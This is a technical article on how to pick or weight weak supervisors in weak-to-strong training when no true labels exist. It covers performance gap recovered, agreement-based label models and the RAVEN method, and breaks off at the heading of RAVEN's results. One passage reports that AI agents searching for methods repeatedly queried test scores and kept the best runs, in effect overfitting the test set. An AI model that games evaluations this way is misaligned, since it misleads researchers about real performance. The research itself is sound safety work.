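# Choosing weak supervisors for weak-to-strong training without ground-truth labels

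## What it means to choose a supervisor without labels

Weak-to-strong training is a machine learning method in which a capable model, the student, learns a task from labels produced by a less capable model, the supervisor. A label is the answer that goes with an example, such as "correct" or "incorrect" for a proposed solution to a science question. Interest in the method comes mostly from AI safety. People may one day have to train AI systems whose work they cannot judge well, and researchers can simulate that situation now by having a weak model teach a strong one.

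A developer often has several weak models that could do the labelling. These may differ in size or training data, and they will disagree about some of the examples. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, describe the resulting problem as deciding which supervisors a given student should learn from and how far it should trust each one. Grading the candidates would be easy if the trainer had true labels (the correct answers, also called ground truth), but it is harder when nobody has them and the trainer must rely on other evidence.

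### How weak-to-strong training works

The set-up comes from *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a 2023 OpenAI paper by Burns, Izmailov and colleagues. For their language tasks, they split each dataset in half. They took a small language model with general training and fine-tuned it, meaning they trained it further on this one task, using the true labels for the first half. This model, the supervisor, then predicted label probabilities for the second half, and the researchers fine-tuned a much larger model, the student, on those predictions. For comparison, they also fine-tuned the large model on true labels. They called the result the strong ceiling because it shows roughly what the student can do when its labels contain no mistakes.

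The student may not end up better than its supervisor, because a student that fitted the weak labels perfectly would reproduce every error in them. Burns and colleagues hoped that a large pretrained model already has most of the knowledge the task requires, so that the labels only have to bring that knowledge out.

Their experiments mostly supported this. They tested models from the GPT-4 family on 22 language datasets, chess puzzles, and reward modelling, where a model predicts which of two chatbot replies people prefer. Students beat their supervisors in almost every setting. On the language tasks, GPT-4 with a supervisor at the level of GPT-2 typically recovered about half of the gap between the supervisor's performance and the ceiling, while on reward modelling students usually recovered only about a tenth. The researchers also tried an extra training term that reinforces the student's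 confidence in its own predictions. For the weakest supervisor and the largest student, it raised the median recovery on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%.

In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) score each weak label for trustworthiness and drop the doubtful ones. They report that students trained this way match and sometimes surpass students trained on true labels in world knowledge, quantitative reasoning and strategy games.

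### Performance gap recovered

The usual measure of success is the performance gap recovered, or PGR. It is the student's gain over its supervisor, divided by the gain that training on true labels would have given:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

Suppose the supervisor answers 60% of test questions correctly, the student 70%, and the same strong model 80% after training on true labels. The student has gained 10 of a possible 20 points, so the PGR is 0.5. A student as accurate as its supervisor scores 0, and one that reaches the ceiling scores 1.

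PGR can also fall below zero, which means the student does worse than its supervisor. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) reports a case on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, with GPT-2 as the supervisor. Plain fine-tuning on the weak labels produced a positive PGR, but adding a confidence term lowered it to −10.76%. A method that helps on most tasks can therefore do harm on a particular one, and the trainer would want to know when that happens.

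The PGR can't be used to choose a supervisor without true labels, because all three of its ingredients are accuracies, which are measured against the correct answers. The ceiling requires true labels for training as well as testing. We can still measure the agreement rate, the share of examples on which two models give the same label, but it doesn't show which model is more accurate. Suppose a student and its supervisor differ on 20% of the examples in a yes/no task. Exactly one of them is right on each of those examples, so the student's accuracy could be anywhere from 20 points above the supervisor's to 20 points below it.

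### Three decisions

"Choosing a supervisor" can mean three different things. The trainer may pick one member of the pool and ignore the rest, or keep several and decide how much weight to give each one's labels. The trainer may also have to decide whether to train on weak labels at all, because the supervisor's own answers, or the strong model's answers without fine-tuning, may be good enough or even better than the results of that training. On chess puzzles, Burns and colleagues found that strong models with much weaker supervisors sometimes did worse than the same models with no fine-tuning.

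The gain from training shows whether a student improves on its supervisor's labels, but the choice of supervisor should depend on the student's final accuracy. Confusing the two decisions gives wrong answers. Suppose two supervisors are available for the same student, whose ceiling is 80%. One is right 60% of the time and yields a student at 70%; the other is right 70% of the time and yields a student at 74%. The weaker supervisor produces the larger gain (10 points against 4) and the higher PGR (0.5 against 0.4), but the stronger one is the right choice because it produces the better student.

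Li and Cai prove a version of this for weighted combinations of supervisors. In their setting, weights that maximise the student's gain can be arbitrarily worse for the student than the best weights. They also show that the two decisions can depend on different facts about the correct answers, so a trainer might know that training helps and still not know how to set the weights. Their result covers students that learn linearly from their labels under squared error, a much simpler case than fine-tuning a whole language model, but the two invented supervisors above establish the distinction between the decisions without that assumption.

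### Reliability and teaching value

A supervisor's reliability is how often its labels are correct. It can be given as one overall figure or separately for each class, because a supervisor might recognise 90% of correct solutions but only half of the incorrect ones. A supervisor's teaching value is how well the student performs after training on its labels. Unlike reliability, teaching value also depends on the student, so the same supervisor may be a good teacher for one model and a poor one for another.

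Label accuracy alone does not determine how well a student performs. Burns and colleagues tested this by flipping some true labels until the error rate matched that of a real weak model, while varying which labels they flipped. In one version the errors fell at random, in another on the longest prompts, and in another on the examples that a strong model got right with the most confidence. The students' results varied widely even though every set of labels was equally accurate.

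Their simpler experiment, with linear classifiers on science questions, suggests why. When the student could imitate the supervisor's mistakes exactly, it hardly improved on the supervisor. When the mistakes were random, the student did substantially better than the labels it had learned from. Random errors have no pattern to learn and average out with enough data, whereas the student learns systematic errors as if they were part of the task.

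Li and Cai make the same point with exact numbers. They construct two cases in which the supervisors have the same average squared error, 5, but the student's error is 3 in one case and 6 in the other. The difference depends only on whether the largest error lies in a direction the student can represent.

It is less clear how much this matters for real supervisors. Burns and colleagues flipped their labels artificially and warn that some of these patterns, especially random noise, are very unlike human errors. Li and Cai's experiments are also all synthetic. In one of them, the rank correlation between a supervisor's accuracy and its value to the student was 0.70 when errors were unstructured and 0.34 when they were structured. Li and Cai leave open whether accuracy and value diverge in the same way in real pools of supervisors. Reliability is probably a fair first estimate of teaching value,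 but nobody can yet say in general how far off that estimate is.

### What counts as label-free

Many methods presented as using only weak labels still depend on true labels indirectly. Under a strict definition, a selection procedure is label-free if changing the task's true labels could not change what it chooses. Researchers may still use true labels afterwards to score the finished student, as long as the score cannot influence the choice.

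Researchers most often break the no-labels condition by using true labels in the validation set, the examples held back from training to compare versions of a model. *Meta Self-Refinement for Robust Learning with Weak Supervision* (2022) calls access to a small validation set with true labels "standard practice" in the older field of weak supervision, where labels come from sources such as keyword rules and cheap crowd work. In *Weaker Than You Think*, Zhu, Shen and colleagues (2023) tested how much this practice contributes by running popular methods on eight language datasets and choosing the settings in different ways. When the validation set had true labels, every method beat the weak labels it had learned from. When it had only weak labels, the methods barely beat them, and the selected models were no better than models with random settings, so much of the apparent success of learning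 from weak labels had come from the true labels used for validation.

That finding applies only partly to weak-to-strong training. In their main language experiments, Burns and colleagues used only weak labels to decide when to stop training, and their students still improved on their supervisors. Early stopping means ending training when the model performs best on held-out examples, before it starts to learn the errors in its labels. When the researchers used true labels to choose that point, PGR on language tasks was 10 percentage points higher than when they used weak labels. They describe using true labels this way as cheating and do not count it as a valid method. Allowing it in a comparison of supervisors would favor the one whose student most needed early stopping.

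True labels can also influence, less obviously, the choice of hyperparameters, which are settings such as the learning rate that a trainer fixes in advance. Burns and colleagues report that they checked results against true labels many times while developing their methods. They limited the labels' influence by tuning only on smaller models and eight of the datasets, and by holding back GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks. A trainer can carry settings over unchanged from another task without breaking the strict rule for the new one, but this assumes that the two tasks are alike.

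Finally, true labels can leak through scores even when the labels stay hidden. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents search for better weak-to-strong methods. The agents could not see the labels, but they could submit predictions any number of times and receive a PGR score each time. Some agents trained models from many random starting points and kept the one that scored best. The researchers concede that their test set had in effect become a validation set.

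In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), agents reached a PGR of 0.97 on a set of chat preferences, where two of the researchers had reached 0.23 after a week of tuning earlier methods. Score feedback does not explain all of that result, since the best method also reached 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, datasets the agents had not used to develop it. The team did, however, allow hyperparameters to be retuned on those datasets. A trial on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, produced no statistically significant improvement. A trainer without true labels could not reach 0.97 the same way, because the scores that guided the agents' search could not be computed without those labels.

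### Where the supervisors get their own knowledge

Most of these experiments still use true labels to train the weak supervisor. Burns and colleagues fine-tuned their supervisors on true labels before hiding those labels from the student, and Wen and colleagues likewise set aside data for training the weak teacher. This is consistent with studying supervision without labels because the weak model stands in for a human supervisor, who brings some competence to the task from education or experience. Fine-tuning on true labels is a quick way to give a small model a comparable, imperfect competence.

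This is compatible with strict label-free selection as long as the true labels aren't used for anything else. An experimenter who has correct answers for half a dataset could hold some back and use them to grade the whole pool in minutes, but the imagined trainer has no such answers. Burns and colleagues also point out that small language models may make different kinds of mistakes than people would. A selection rule that works on a pool of small models has therefore been tested only on the errors those models make.

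Researchers have taken three positions on how to choose a supervisor without labels. The first is that supervisors' reliability can be inferred from how much they agree, an idea that Dawid and Skene turned into a statistical model in 1979. The second is that the student can be used to identify the best supervisor. *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, by Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur, suggests using misfit, the disagreement that remains between a trained student and its supervisor, as a guide. The third is that some true labels are needed, and Li and Cai prove that unlabelled data alone are not enough for linear students. The dispute is over whether supervisors' errors are independent enough for their agreement to be informative, whether a good supervisor resembles the student or differs from it, and whether choosing one supervisor works better than combining several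 or filtering their labels.

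## The view that agreement between supervisors reveals their reliability

A trainer can grade supervisors without true labels by comparing the supervisors' labels with each other. If two models make their mistakes independently, only the correct answer makes their labels tend to match, so a model that often agrees with the others is probably often right. Researchers have derived exact formulas from this idea, mostly for crowdsourcing (paying many people online to label data) and for weak supervision with hand-written rules. The formulas need only the supervisors' labels on unlabelled examples, so they meet the strict definition of label-free selection, and the trainer can apply them before training any students.

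### How agreement rates determine accuracy

Take a task with two classes, coded +1 and −1, and suppose that each supervisor is equally accurate on both. Multiplying a supervisor's label by the true label gives +1 when the supervisor is right and −1 when it is wrong. The mean of that product over many examples is

a = 2 × accuracy − 1

A supervisor with 90% accuracy has a = 0.8, and one that guesses has a = 0.

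The trainer can't compute a directly, because that requires true labels. But the trainer can multiply the labels that supervisors 1 and 2 give each example and average the products to get m₁₂. The product is +1 where they agree and −1 where they disagree, so m₁₂ equals twice their agreement rate minus 1.

Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Three-rious*, use a link between this observable number and the two hidden accuracies. Multiplying both labels by the true label leaves their product unchanged, because the true label then enters twice and its square is 1. Now assume conditional independence, which means that once we know the true label, one supervisor's answer carries no information about another's. The mean of the product is then the product of the means:

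m₁₂ = a₁ a₂

Three supervisors give three equations of this kind, and solving them for the first supervisor gives

a₁ = √(m₁₂ m₁₃ / m₂₃)

Suppose the three supervisors are right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time. Supervisors 1 and 2 agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens on 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74 of the examples. The agreement rate is 0.66 for supervisors 1 and 3 and 0.62 for supervisors 2 and 3. A trainer who sees only these rates can compute m₁₂ = 0.48, m₁₃ = 0.32 and m₂₃ = 0.24. The formula then gives a₁ = √(0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24) = 0.8, which corresponds to an accuracy of 90%. The matching formulas give a₂ = 0.6 and a₃ = 0.4, or accuracies of 80% and 70%.

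The same reasoning works for more than two classes if a supervisor's wrong answers are spread evenly over the wrong classes. In *Spectral Methods meet EM*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2014) measure each accuracy by its distance from 1/K, the accuracy of guessing among K classes. For two supervisors, the product of these distances equals (K − 1)/K times the amount by which their agreement rate exceeds 1/K. With four classes and accuracies of 70% and 60%, the agreement rate is 46%, and both sides of the equation equal 0.1575.

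### Why the method needs three supervisors

The agreement rate between two supervisors gives one equation with two unknowns, their accuracies. An agreement rate of 0.74 fits accuracies of 90% and 80%, but it fits 98% and 75% equally well, and no amount of unlabelled data can separate these cases. A third supervisor adds one unknown and two equations, which is enough to solve for all three accuracies.

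Even with three supervisors, the agreement rates fit two sets of accuracies. Accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70% produce the same agreement rates as 10%, 20% and 30%, because reversing every answer changes none of the agreements. The trainer needs an outside assumption to choose between them, usually that the supervisors do better than chance.

This assumption need not hold for every member of the pool. The sign of m₁₂ shows whether supervisors 1 and 2 are on the same side of chance, so the agreement rates split the pool into two groups, and the trainer only has to know which group is better. Parisi, Strino and colleagues (2013), in *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data*, identify the better group by assuming that most supervisors beat chance. For their simplest model, Zhang, Chen and colleagues assume only that the supervisors' average accuracy is above chance. A trainer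 whose weak models have learned anything about the task can probably accept either assumption. Conditional independence is a much stronger assumption. Supervisors that share errors violate it, and they look more accurate than they are because they agree more often than their accuracy justifies.

### Dawid and Skene's model

The formula above also assumes that each supervisor is equally accurate on every class, which may not be true of real supervisors. Dawid and Skene's 1979 model lets accuracy differ from class to class. It is an early label model, a statistical model that infers supervisors' reliabilities and the likely true labels from their votes alone.

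In the model, each supervisor has a confusion matrix with one row for each true class and one column for each answer. The entry Cᵢ(k, l) is the probability that supervisor i answers l when the true class is k. The diagonal entries are the supervisor's accuracy on each class, and the others are the rates of each kind of mistake. The model also includes the class frequency w(k), the share of examples whose true class is k.

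Li and Yu (2014), in *Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing*, distinguish three versions by how much freedom each allows the confusion matrix:

- In the general version, every kind of mistake has its own probability. With four classes, that takes 12 numbers per supervisor.
- The class-conditional version gives a supervisor a separate accuracy on each class but spreads its mistakes evenly over the wrong answers, which takes four numbers.
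- The one-coin version uses a single accuracy for all classes.

With two classes, each question has only one wrong answer, so the general and class-conditional versions are the same. Li and Yu note that the general version often overfits small datasets, meaning it fits chance patterns in the data.

To fit the model, Dawid and Skene look for the confusion matrices and class frequencies that make the observed votes most probable. Write zᵢⱼ for supervisor i's answer on example j. If the true class were k, conditional independence would make the probability of all the answers on that example the product of the individual probabilities. The true class is unknown, so the model adds up the possibilities, weighted by class frequency. Multiplying over all examples gives the likelihood:

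L = Πⱼ Σₖ w(k) Πᵢ Cᵢ(k, zᵢⱼ)

Maximising this directly is hard. If the trainer knew the true labels, they could estimate the confusion matrices by counting, and if they knew the confusion matrices, they could infer the likely labels with Bayes' rule. The expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm alternates between these two easier problems, usually starting with the majority vote as a first guess at the labels.

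The E-step takes the current confusion matrices and class frequencies and computes, for each example, the probability qⱼ(k) that its true class is k:

qⱼ(k) = w(k) Πᵢ Cᵢ(k, zᵢⱼ) / Σₗ w(l) Πᵢ Cᵢ(l, zᵢⱼ)

The M-step treats those probabilities as fractional labels and counts again:

Cᵢ(k, l) = Σⱼ qⱼ(k) 1(zᵢⱼ = l) / Σⱼ qⱼ(k)

w(k) = Σⱼ qⱼ(k) / n

Here n is the number of examples, and 1(zᵢⱼ = l) equals 1 when supervisor i answered l and 0 otherwise.

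Suppose the current estimates are the accuracies from the earlier example, with both classes equally common. Supervisor 1 labels an example positive and the other two label it negative. If the example is positive, this pattern has probability 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.054. If it is negative, the probability is 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.056. The E-step therefore gives a probability of 0.054 / 0.110, or about 0.49, that the example is positive. In the M-step, supervisor 1's answer counts as 0.49 of a correct answer on a positive example and 0.51 of a mistake on a negative one. The two steps repeat until the estimates stop changing.

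Three supervisors are again enough for two classes. Each supervisor has two unknown accuracies, one per class, and the class frequencies add one more unknown, making seven. Three yes/no votes can form eight patterns, whose frequencies sum to one, so the data give seven independent numbers. With two supervisors there would be five unknowns and only three numbers. Each supervisor's votes must carry some information about the class, and both classes must occur in the data.

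### Faster and safer estimates

EM raises the likelihood at every round, but the likelihood can have several peaks and EM may stop at a low one. To avoid this, researchers have developed methods that compute the reliabilities directly or at least give EM a better starting point.

Parisi and colleagues work with the covariance between two supervisors' labels, which measures how far the labels move together beyond what each supervisor's overall share of positive answers would produce. They score each supervisor by its balanced accuracy π, the average of its accuracies on the two classes. Under conditional independence, the covariance of supervisors i and j is

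(2πᵢ − 1)(2πⱼ − 1)(1 − b²)

where b is the difference between the shares of positive and negative examples. This has the same product form as the agreement identity, but it holds even when a supervisor is better on one class than on the other.

In a square table of these covariances, each off-diagonal entry is the product of two numbers, one for each supervisor in the pair. The table's leading eigenvector lists these numbers, once the diagonal has suitable values. Each entry of the eigenvector is proportional to 2π − 1 for one supervisor, so sorting the entries ranks the pool. The trainer doesn't need to know the class frequencies, because they rescale every entry by the same factor.

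Zhang, Chen and colleagues use a related calculation to start EM for any number of classes. They divide the workers into three groups and average the labels within each, so that the groups act like three supervisors. They recover an average confusion matrix for each group from how the groups' labels vary together, in pairs and all three at once. They then estimate each worker's own matrix by comparing the worker with a group that the worker doesn't belong to. The method requires that the groups' matrices be invertible and that, within each group, the correct answer be more probable on average than any particular wrong one. The researchers prove that, given enough workers and examples, a single round of EM from this start achieves the best possible rate of error, up to a logarithmic factor.

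In 2016, Ratner and colleagues introduced data programming, which applies label models to hand-written rules. A user writes short programs that each label some of the data and abstain on the rest. One program might search television captions for a politician's name to find interviews. A label model estimates the programs' accuracy and combines their votes into probabilistic labels. A separate model then learns from those labels. This closely resembles weak-to-strong training with several supervisors, with the rules in place of the weak models and the final model as the student.

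Earlier systems of this kind fitted the label model through many small adjustments. FlyingSquid, a system by Fu and colleagues, instead applies the square-root formula to three sources at a time. It learned the sources' accuracies 170 times faster on average on tasks with simple structure. With more than three sources, different triplets give slightly different answers, so FlyingSquid takes the mean or median over all of them. When the researchers used randomly chosen triplets instead, performance fell by an average of 23.8 points.

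### Accuracies near chance

Because these estimates come from a finite number of examples, they become unstable when supervisors are barely better than guessing. The formula for a₁ divides by m₂₃. If supervisors 2 and 3 are both right 55% of the time, m₂₃ is only 0.01, while the sampling error on 1,000 examples is about 0.03, so the estimate of m₂₃ could easily be zero or negative. Reducing the sampling error to a tenth of m₂₃ would take about a million examples. In the earlier example, where m₂₃ was 0.24, about 1,600 would be enough.

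The theoretical guarantees have the same weakness. Fu and colleagues bound the error of their estimates by a quantity that grows with 1/a⁵, where a belongs to the source closest to chance. Halving a, for instance by going from 60% accuracy to 55%, makes the bound 32 times larger. For the one-coin version, the number of examples that Zhang, Chen and colleagues require grows with the sixth power of 1/κ, where κ is the distance from chance of the third most informative worker. The requirement depends on the third because their method grades each worker against the two others that show the strongest agreement. Three good supervisors can therefore be enough to estimate the reliability of everyone in a pool that also contains poor ones. Both results are upper limits, so a trainer may need far fewer examples in practice.

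Unlabelled examples are easy to get, but more of them only sharpen the estimates of reliability. Zhang, Chen and colleagues also prove that if there are too few workers, given their combined ability, every method will mislabel a fixed share of the examples, however many there are. A pool of three or four weak models may be easy to assess for reliability but still too small to reveal most of the true labels.

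### From estimated accuracies to a choice

The simplest way to use the estimates is to pick the supervisor with the highest one. Parisi and colleagues simulated this with 100 independent classifiers and 600 unlabelled examples. The classifiers' balanced accuracies ranged from 30% to 80%, so some were worse than guessing. The classifier that their method ranked first was the most accurate in at least 80% of runs, and the most accurate classifier was among the top five in more than 99%. They point out that even 600 true labels would not always have identified the most accurate classifier.

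But a ranking by balanced accuracy can differ from a ranking by overall accuracy. Suppose 90% of examples are positive. One supervisor is right on 95% of positives and 60% of negatives, and another is right on 80% of positives and 90% of negatives. The second has the higher balanced accuracy (85% against 77.5%), but the first produces more correct labels (91.5% against 81%). A trainer who cares about total errors would also have to estimate the class frequencies, as the Dawid-Skene model does. All of these methods estimate reliability without using the student, so the ranking may not match how well the student learns from each supervisor.

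The estimates can also become weights in a vote. For two classes and one-coin supervisors, the most probable label comes from adding up the votes with the weight

log(accuracy / (1 − accuracy))

plus a term for the class frequencies if they are unequal. This is the log-odds of a correct answer. A supervisor at 90% gets a weight of 2.20, one at 80% gets 1.39 and one at 70% gets 0.85. A supervisor at 50% gets no weight, and one below 50% gets a negative weight, so its answers count as evidence for the opposite class. With K classes, the accuracy inside the logarithm is multiplied by K − 1, as An and Dasgupta (2024), in *Convergence Behavior of an Adversarial Weak Supervision Method*, show. Parisi and colleagues use the eigenvector entries themselves as weights, which approximates the log-odds rule when accuracies are close to 50%.

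Weighting the votes makes no difference in the running example. The two weaker supervisors have a combined weight of 2.23, just above the 2.20 of supervisor 1, the strongest, so the weighted vote always matches the majority vote. Either vote is right 90.2% of the time, barely better than supervisor 1 alone. If the third supervisor's accuracy falls to 65%, its weight drops to 0.62 and supervisor 1 outvotes the other two. The weighted vote is then right 90% of the time, and the majority vote only 88.9%. A trainer who knew the accuracies could therefore avoid using a majority vote that does worse than supervisor 1 alone.

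The label model also gives a probability for each label. When the strongest supervisor in the original example disagrees with the other two, a majority vote gives "negative", while the label model gives almost exactly even odds. A student can train on that probability and learn less from the doubtful case. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *WRENCH*, found that training on probabilities usually worked better than training on definite labels, particularly when the final model was large and pretrained.

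### Comparisons with majority voting

Majority voting requires no estimates, so a label model is only worth using if it does better. Label models have done better on labels from people. Zhang, Chen and colleagues tested the general Dawid-Skene model on five crowdsourced datasets with 39 to 762 workers each, and it made fewer errors than majority voting on all five. On judgements of whether web pages were relevant to a search, the error rate fell from 26.93% to 15.74%. Starting EM from their own calculation instead of the majority vote changed the error rates by at most about one percentage point.

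An and Dasgupta got very different results on ten datasets where the labels came from rules of thumb and other weak classifiers. They used the one-coin version and also started EM from the majority vote. The one-coin version beat majority voting on two datasets, tied on two and lost on six. Its error rate for detecting spam in YouTube comments was 52.40%, which is worse than a coin toss.

| Source of labels | Dataset | Majority voting, % error | Dawid-Skene, % error |
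|---|---|---|---|
| People | Bird species | 24.07 | 11.11 |
| People | Textual entailment | 10.31 | 7.12 |
| People | Document quality | 34.86 | 30.02 |
| People | Dog breeds | 19.58 | 16.66 |
| People | Web search relevance | 26.93 | 15.74 |
| Rules and classifiers | AwA | 1.31 | 2.11 |
| Rules and classifiers | Basketball | 24.54 | 11.29 |
| Rules and classifiers | Cancer | 52.05 | 52.05 |
| Rules and classifiers | Cardio | 34.95 | 39.79 |
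| Rules and classifiers | Domain | 45.73 | 80.17 |
| Rules and classifiers | IMDb | 29.40 | 49.81 |
| Rules and classifiers | OBS | 27.62 | 27.62 |
| Rules and classifiers | SMS | 31.92 | 9.67 |
| Rules and classifiers | Yelp | 31.84 | 46.74 |
| Rules and classifiers | YouTube | 18.79 | 52.40 |

The two halves of the table differ in more than the source of the labels. Zhang, Chen and colleagues had many more labellers, and their version of the model was more flexible on the tasks with several classes. Still, the pattern fits the theory, since people who work separately may make nearly independent errors, while rules that look for similar words in the same text probably don't.

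WRENCH is the broadest comparison, with 22 datasets and more than 120 combinations of methods. No label model won consistently on the 14 classification datasets. Majority voting was part of at least one of the three best combinations on seven of them. When another label model beat majority voting, the gap was sometimes tiny (88.86% against 88.48% on IMDb film reviews) and sometimes large. On finding married couples in news articles, FlyingSquid's labels led to an F1 score of 56.52, against 46.28 for majority voting. F1 combines the share of true cases a model finds with the share of its findings that are correct. Majority voting and MeTaL, a later form of data programming, were the best label models on average across the classification datasets, and Zhang, Yu and colleagues recommend trying those two first.

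The other eight datasets involve marking names and similar items in text. On these, majority voting had an average F1 of 64.38, ahead of Dawid-Skene (57.84) and FlyingSquid (38.64) but slightly behind data programming (65.27). The best label model (66.32) used the text as well as the votes, so it relied on more than agreement to infer reliability.

Fu and colleagues report better results for FlyingSquid. Models trained on its labels beat models trained on majority votes on all three standard datasets and all four video tasks. The margin was 0.5 F1 points on detecting commercials and about 30 points on finding married couples. Data programming scored lower than majority voting on three of the four video tasks, including one where its F1 was 8.7 against 58.0. However, Fu and colleagues tuned the settings of both the label model and the final model on a set of true labels, so these results don't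 meet the strict no-labels condition.

*Data Consistency for Weakly Supervised Learning* (Arachie and Huang, 2022) compared the accuracy of the labels themselves on four datasets. FlyingSquid was 8.3 percentage points better than majority voting on clothing images and 3.5 points better on IMDb reviews. On two other sets of reviews, it was half a point better on one and 1.4 points worse on the other.

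Differences in accuracy between sources explain part of this variation. Zhang, Yu and colleagues generated artificial sources with independent errors and changed how much their accuracies differed. The label models' results diverged as the accuracies spread out. When they built real rules and kept only the most accurate ones, the label models all performed about the same. A trainer therefore has little to gain from estimating the reliability of supervisors of similar quality, and the most to gain when the pool mixes good and bad supervisors. None of these comparisons used language models as supervisors, so they offer only indirect evidence about weak-to-strong training.

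### Why correct accuracies may not be enough

An and Dasgupta also prove that one-coin Dawid-Skene with EM can fail in a way that better estimates would not fix. Of all the sets of labels that weighted votes of this kind could produce, they identify the one closest to the true label probabilities. They call a method consistent if it can reach this set on every problem, and they show that one-coin Dawid-Skene with EM cannot.

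Their proof uses a problem where EM moves away from the best labels even when it starts from them. The M-step estimates the supervisors' accuracies and the class frequencies from those labels and gets both exactly right. The E-step then combines the votes with a formula that assumes conditional independence, and this produces worse labels. Since the inputs were correct, the error comes from the formula.

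This doesn't contradict the guarantees of Zhang, Chen and colleagues, which apply when the supervisors behave as the model assumes. An and Dasgupta note that when data do come from the one-coin model, combining the votes with the measured accuracies gives the right label probabilities as the dataset grows. Their own result concerns the many real problems where that assumption fails.

They also measured how much each source of error mattered on two of their datasets. On AwA, a set of animal images, the labels would have remained well short of the best ones even with the correct accuracies. On SMS spam, the correct accuracies would have brought the labels close to the best ones, and most of the avoidable error came from EM's poor estimates. A trainer who picks a single supervisor doesn't use the voting formula, so the choice could still be sound in a case like AwA if the estimated accuracies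 rank the supervisors correctly. In a case like SMS, where the estimates themselves are wrong, the trainer could pick the wrong supervisor.

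## The view that the student can identify the best supervisor

Label models evaluate supervisors using only their votes, but the trainer also has the student, which is more capable than any of the supervisors. Although the student hasn't learned the task yet, pretraining may have given it most of the knowledge the task requires. The second view is that the trainer can use this knowledge to evaluate the supervisors, and that the best supervisor should be the one whose labels the student fits most easily, or whose labels are closest to the student's own predictions.

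### Why correct labels might be easier to fit

A neural network turns each input into a list of numbers, called its representation, and computes an answer from that list. Suppose that, after pretraining, a simple boundary already separates the student's representations of correct and incorrect solutions to science questions. The student can then learn correct labels quickly. A supervisor's mistakes come from its own limitations, such as a tendency to reject long solutions, and may not follow any simple boundary in the student's representation. If they don't, the student would fit the correct labels better than the mistaken ones. Its cross-entropy loss, which is low when it gives high probability to the labels it is learning, would therefore be lowest when it trains on labels from the supervisor with the fewest mistakes.

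Research on training without a supervisor gives this idea some support. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) presents an algorithm that searches for labels that are logically consistent and that a pretrained model can predict from one another. The paper reports that an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet, trained with this algorithm and no human labels, performed comparably to a version trained with human supervision. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) states that such methods succeed only if the probabilities the model assigns before this training closely approximate the process that generated the data. By the same reasoning, a student might grade supervisors well on tasks that resemble its pretraining data and badly on others.

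Neither work ranks supervisors. The simplest way to rank them is to fine-tune a separate copy of the student on each supervisor's labels and pick the supervisor that leaves the lowest loss, but this can pick a useless supervisor over a good one. In a yes/no task with equally common classes, a supervisor that always answers "yes" is right half the time, and the student can fit its labels perfectly, for a loss of 0. A supervisor that is right 90% of the time and errs at random leaves a loss of about 0.33 on new examples, because no student can predict which of its labels are wrong.

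Less extreme cases have the same problem. A student fits systematic errors more easily than random ones, and it also inherits them. So when two supervisors are equally accurate, the rule tends to pick the one whose mistakes will do more damage. Charikar and colleagues interpret misfit, the disagreement that remains after training, in the opposite way, as a sign that the student has improved on its supervisor.

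Other scores computed from the student may be more informative than its loss. *In Good GRACEs* (2025) compares four predictors of how well a small model does at mathematics after learning from a larger one. One was the student's loss on the teacher's answers before training, but a score based on the student's gradients, the adjustments that the training examples call for, correlated best with the student's final accuracy. Those teachers were stronger than their students, so the result may not carry over to weak supervisors. *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) tests a label-free score in the weak-to-strong direction, with pools of 150, 22 and 28 weak models. The score compares the representations of student and supervisor and correlated strongly with the student's performance, even when the researchers fine-tuned a whole language model.

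### How RAVEN sets the weights

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) train one student on the whole pool of supervisors and compare each supervisor with that student. Being easy to fit therefore doesn't help a supervisor that always answers "yes", unless the student also leans towards "yes".

The RAVEN method addresses distribution shift, where supervisors label data unlike the data they learned from. For example, a model trained on tissue slides from some hospitals might have to label slides from another. In the image experiments, the supervisors for each dataset had accuracies within two percentage points of each other on familiar validation data, but differed much more on the new data. A trainer who looked only at validation accuracy could not have told which supervisor to use.

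RAVEN starts with a warm-up on the examples that all the supervisors label the same way. During the warm-up, which takes between 10% and 50% of the training steps, the student learns from an equally weighted average of the supervisors' predicted probabilities. RAVEN then adds the remaining examples. For each batch, it updates both the student and the supervisors' weights to reduce the loss between the student's predictions and the weighted average of the supervisors' labels. It rescales the weights so that they stay positive and add up to 1.

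The weight update favours the supervisor closest to the student. Write θᵢ for the weight of supervisor i, fᵢ(k) for the probability it gives to class k, and s(k) for the student's probability. With the student held fixed, the loss is

loss = Σᵢ θᵢ Cᵢ

where Cᵢ is the average over examples of −Σₖ fᵢ(k) log s(k), the cross-entropy between supervisor i and the student. This sum is linear in the weights, so putting all the weight on the supervisor with the smallest Cᵢ minimises it. If three supervisors have cross-entropies of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7, equal weights give a loss of 0.53, and giving the first supervisor all the weight reduces it to 0.4. No mixture does better. RAVEN moves in small steps while the student is also changing, so the weights shift gradually and may never reach that extreme.

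This also explains the warm-up. An untrained student's predictions are poor, and early in training RAVEN could reduce the loss by shifting weight to whichever supervisor's labels happened to resemble them.

Measuring closeness by cross-entropy favors supervisors that are confident as well as ones that agree with the student. Suppose the student gives "positive" a probability of 80%. A supervisor that also gives it 80% has a cross-entropy of 0.50, while one that gives it 100% has 0.22. The second supervisor gets more weight, although the first matches the student exactly. This helps if better supervisors are also more confident, as Jeon and colleagues assume in their analysis, but an overconfident supervisor would get the same advantage.

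The linear formula describes only the image tasks, so the argument about the closest supervisor is exact only for them. For text classification, RAVEN averages the supervisors' raw scores before converting them into probabilities, so the loss is not linear in the weights. For preference tasks, the weights affect how strongly the student learns to favour one reply over another.

### RAVEN's results

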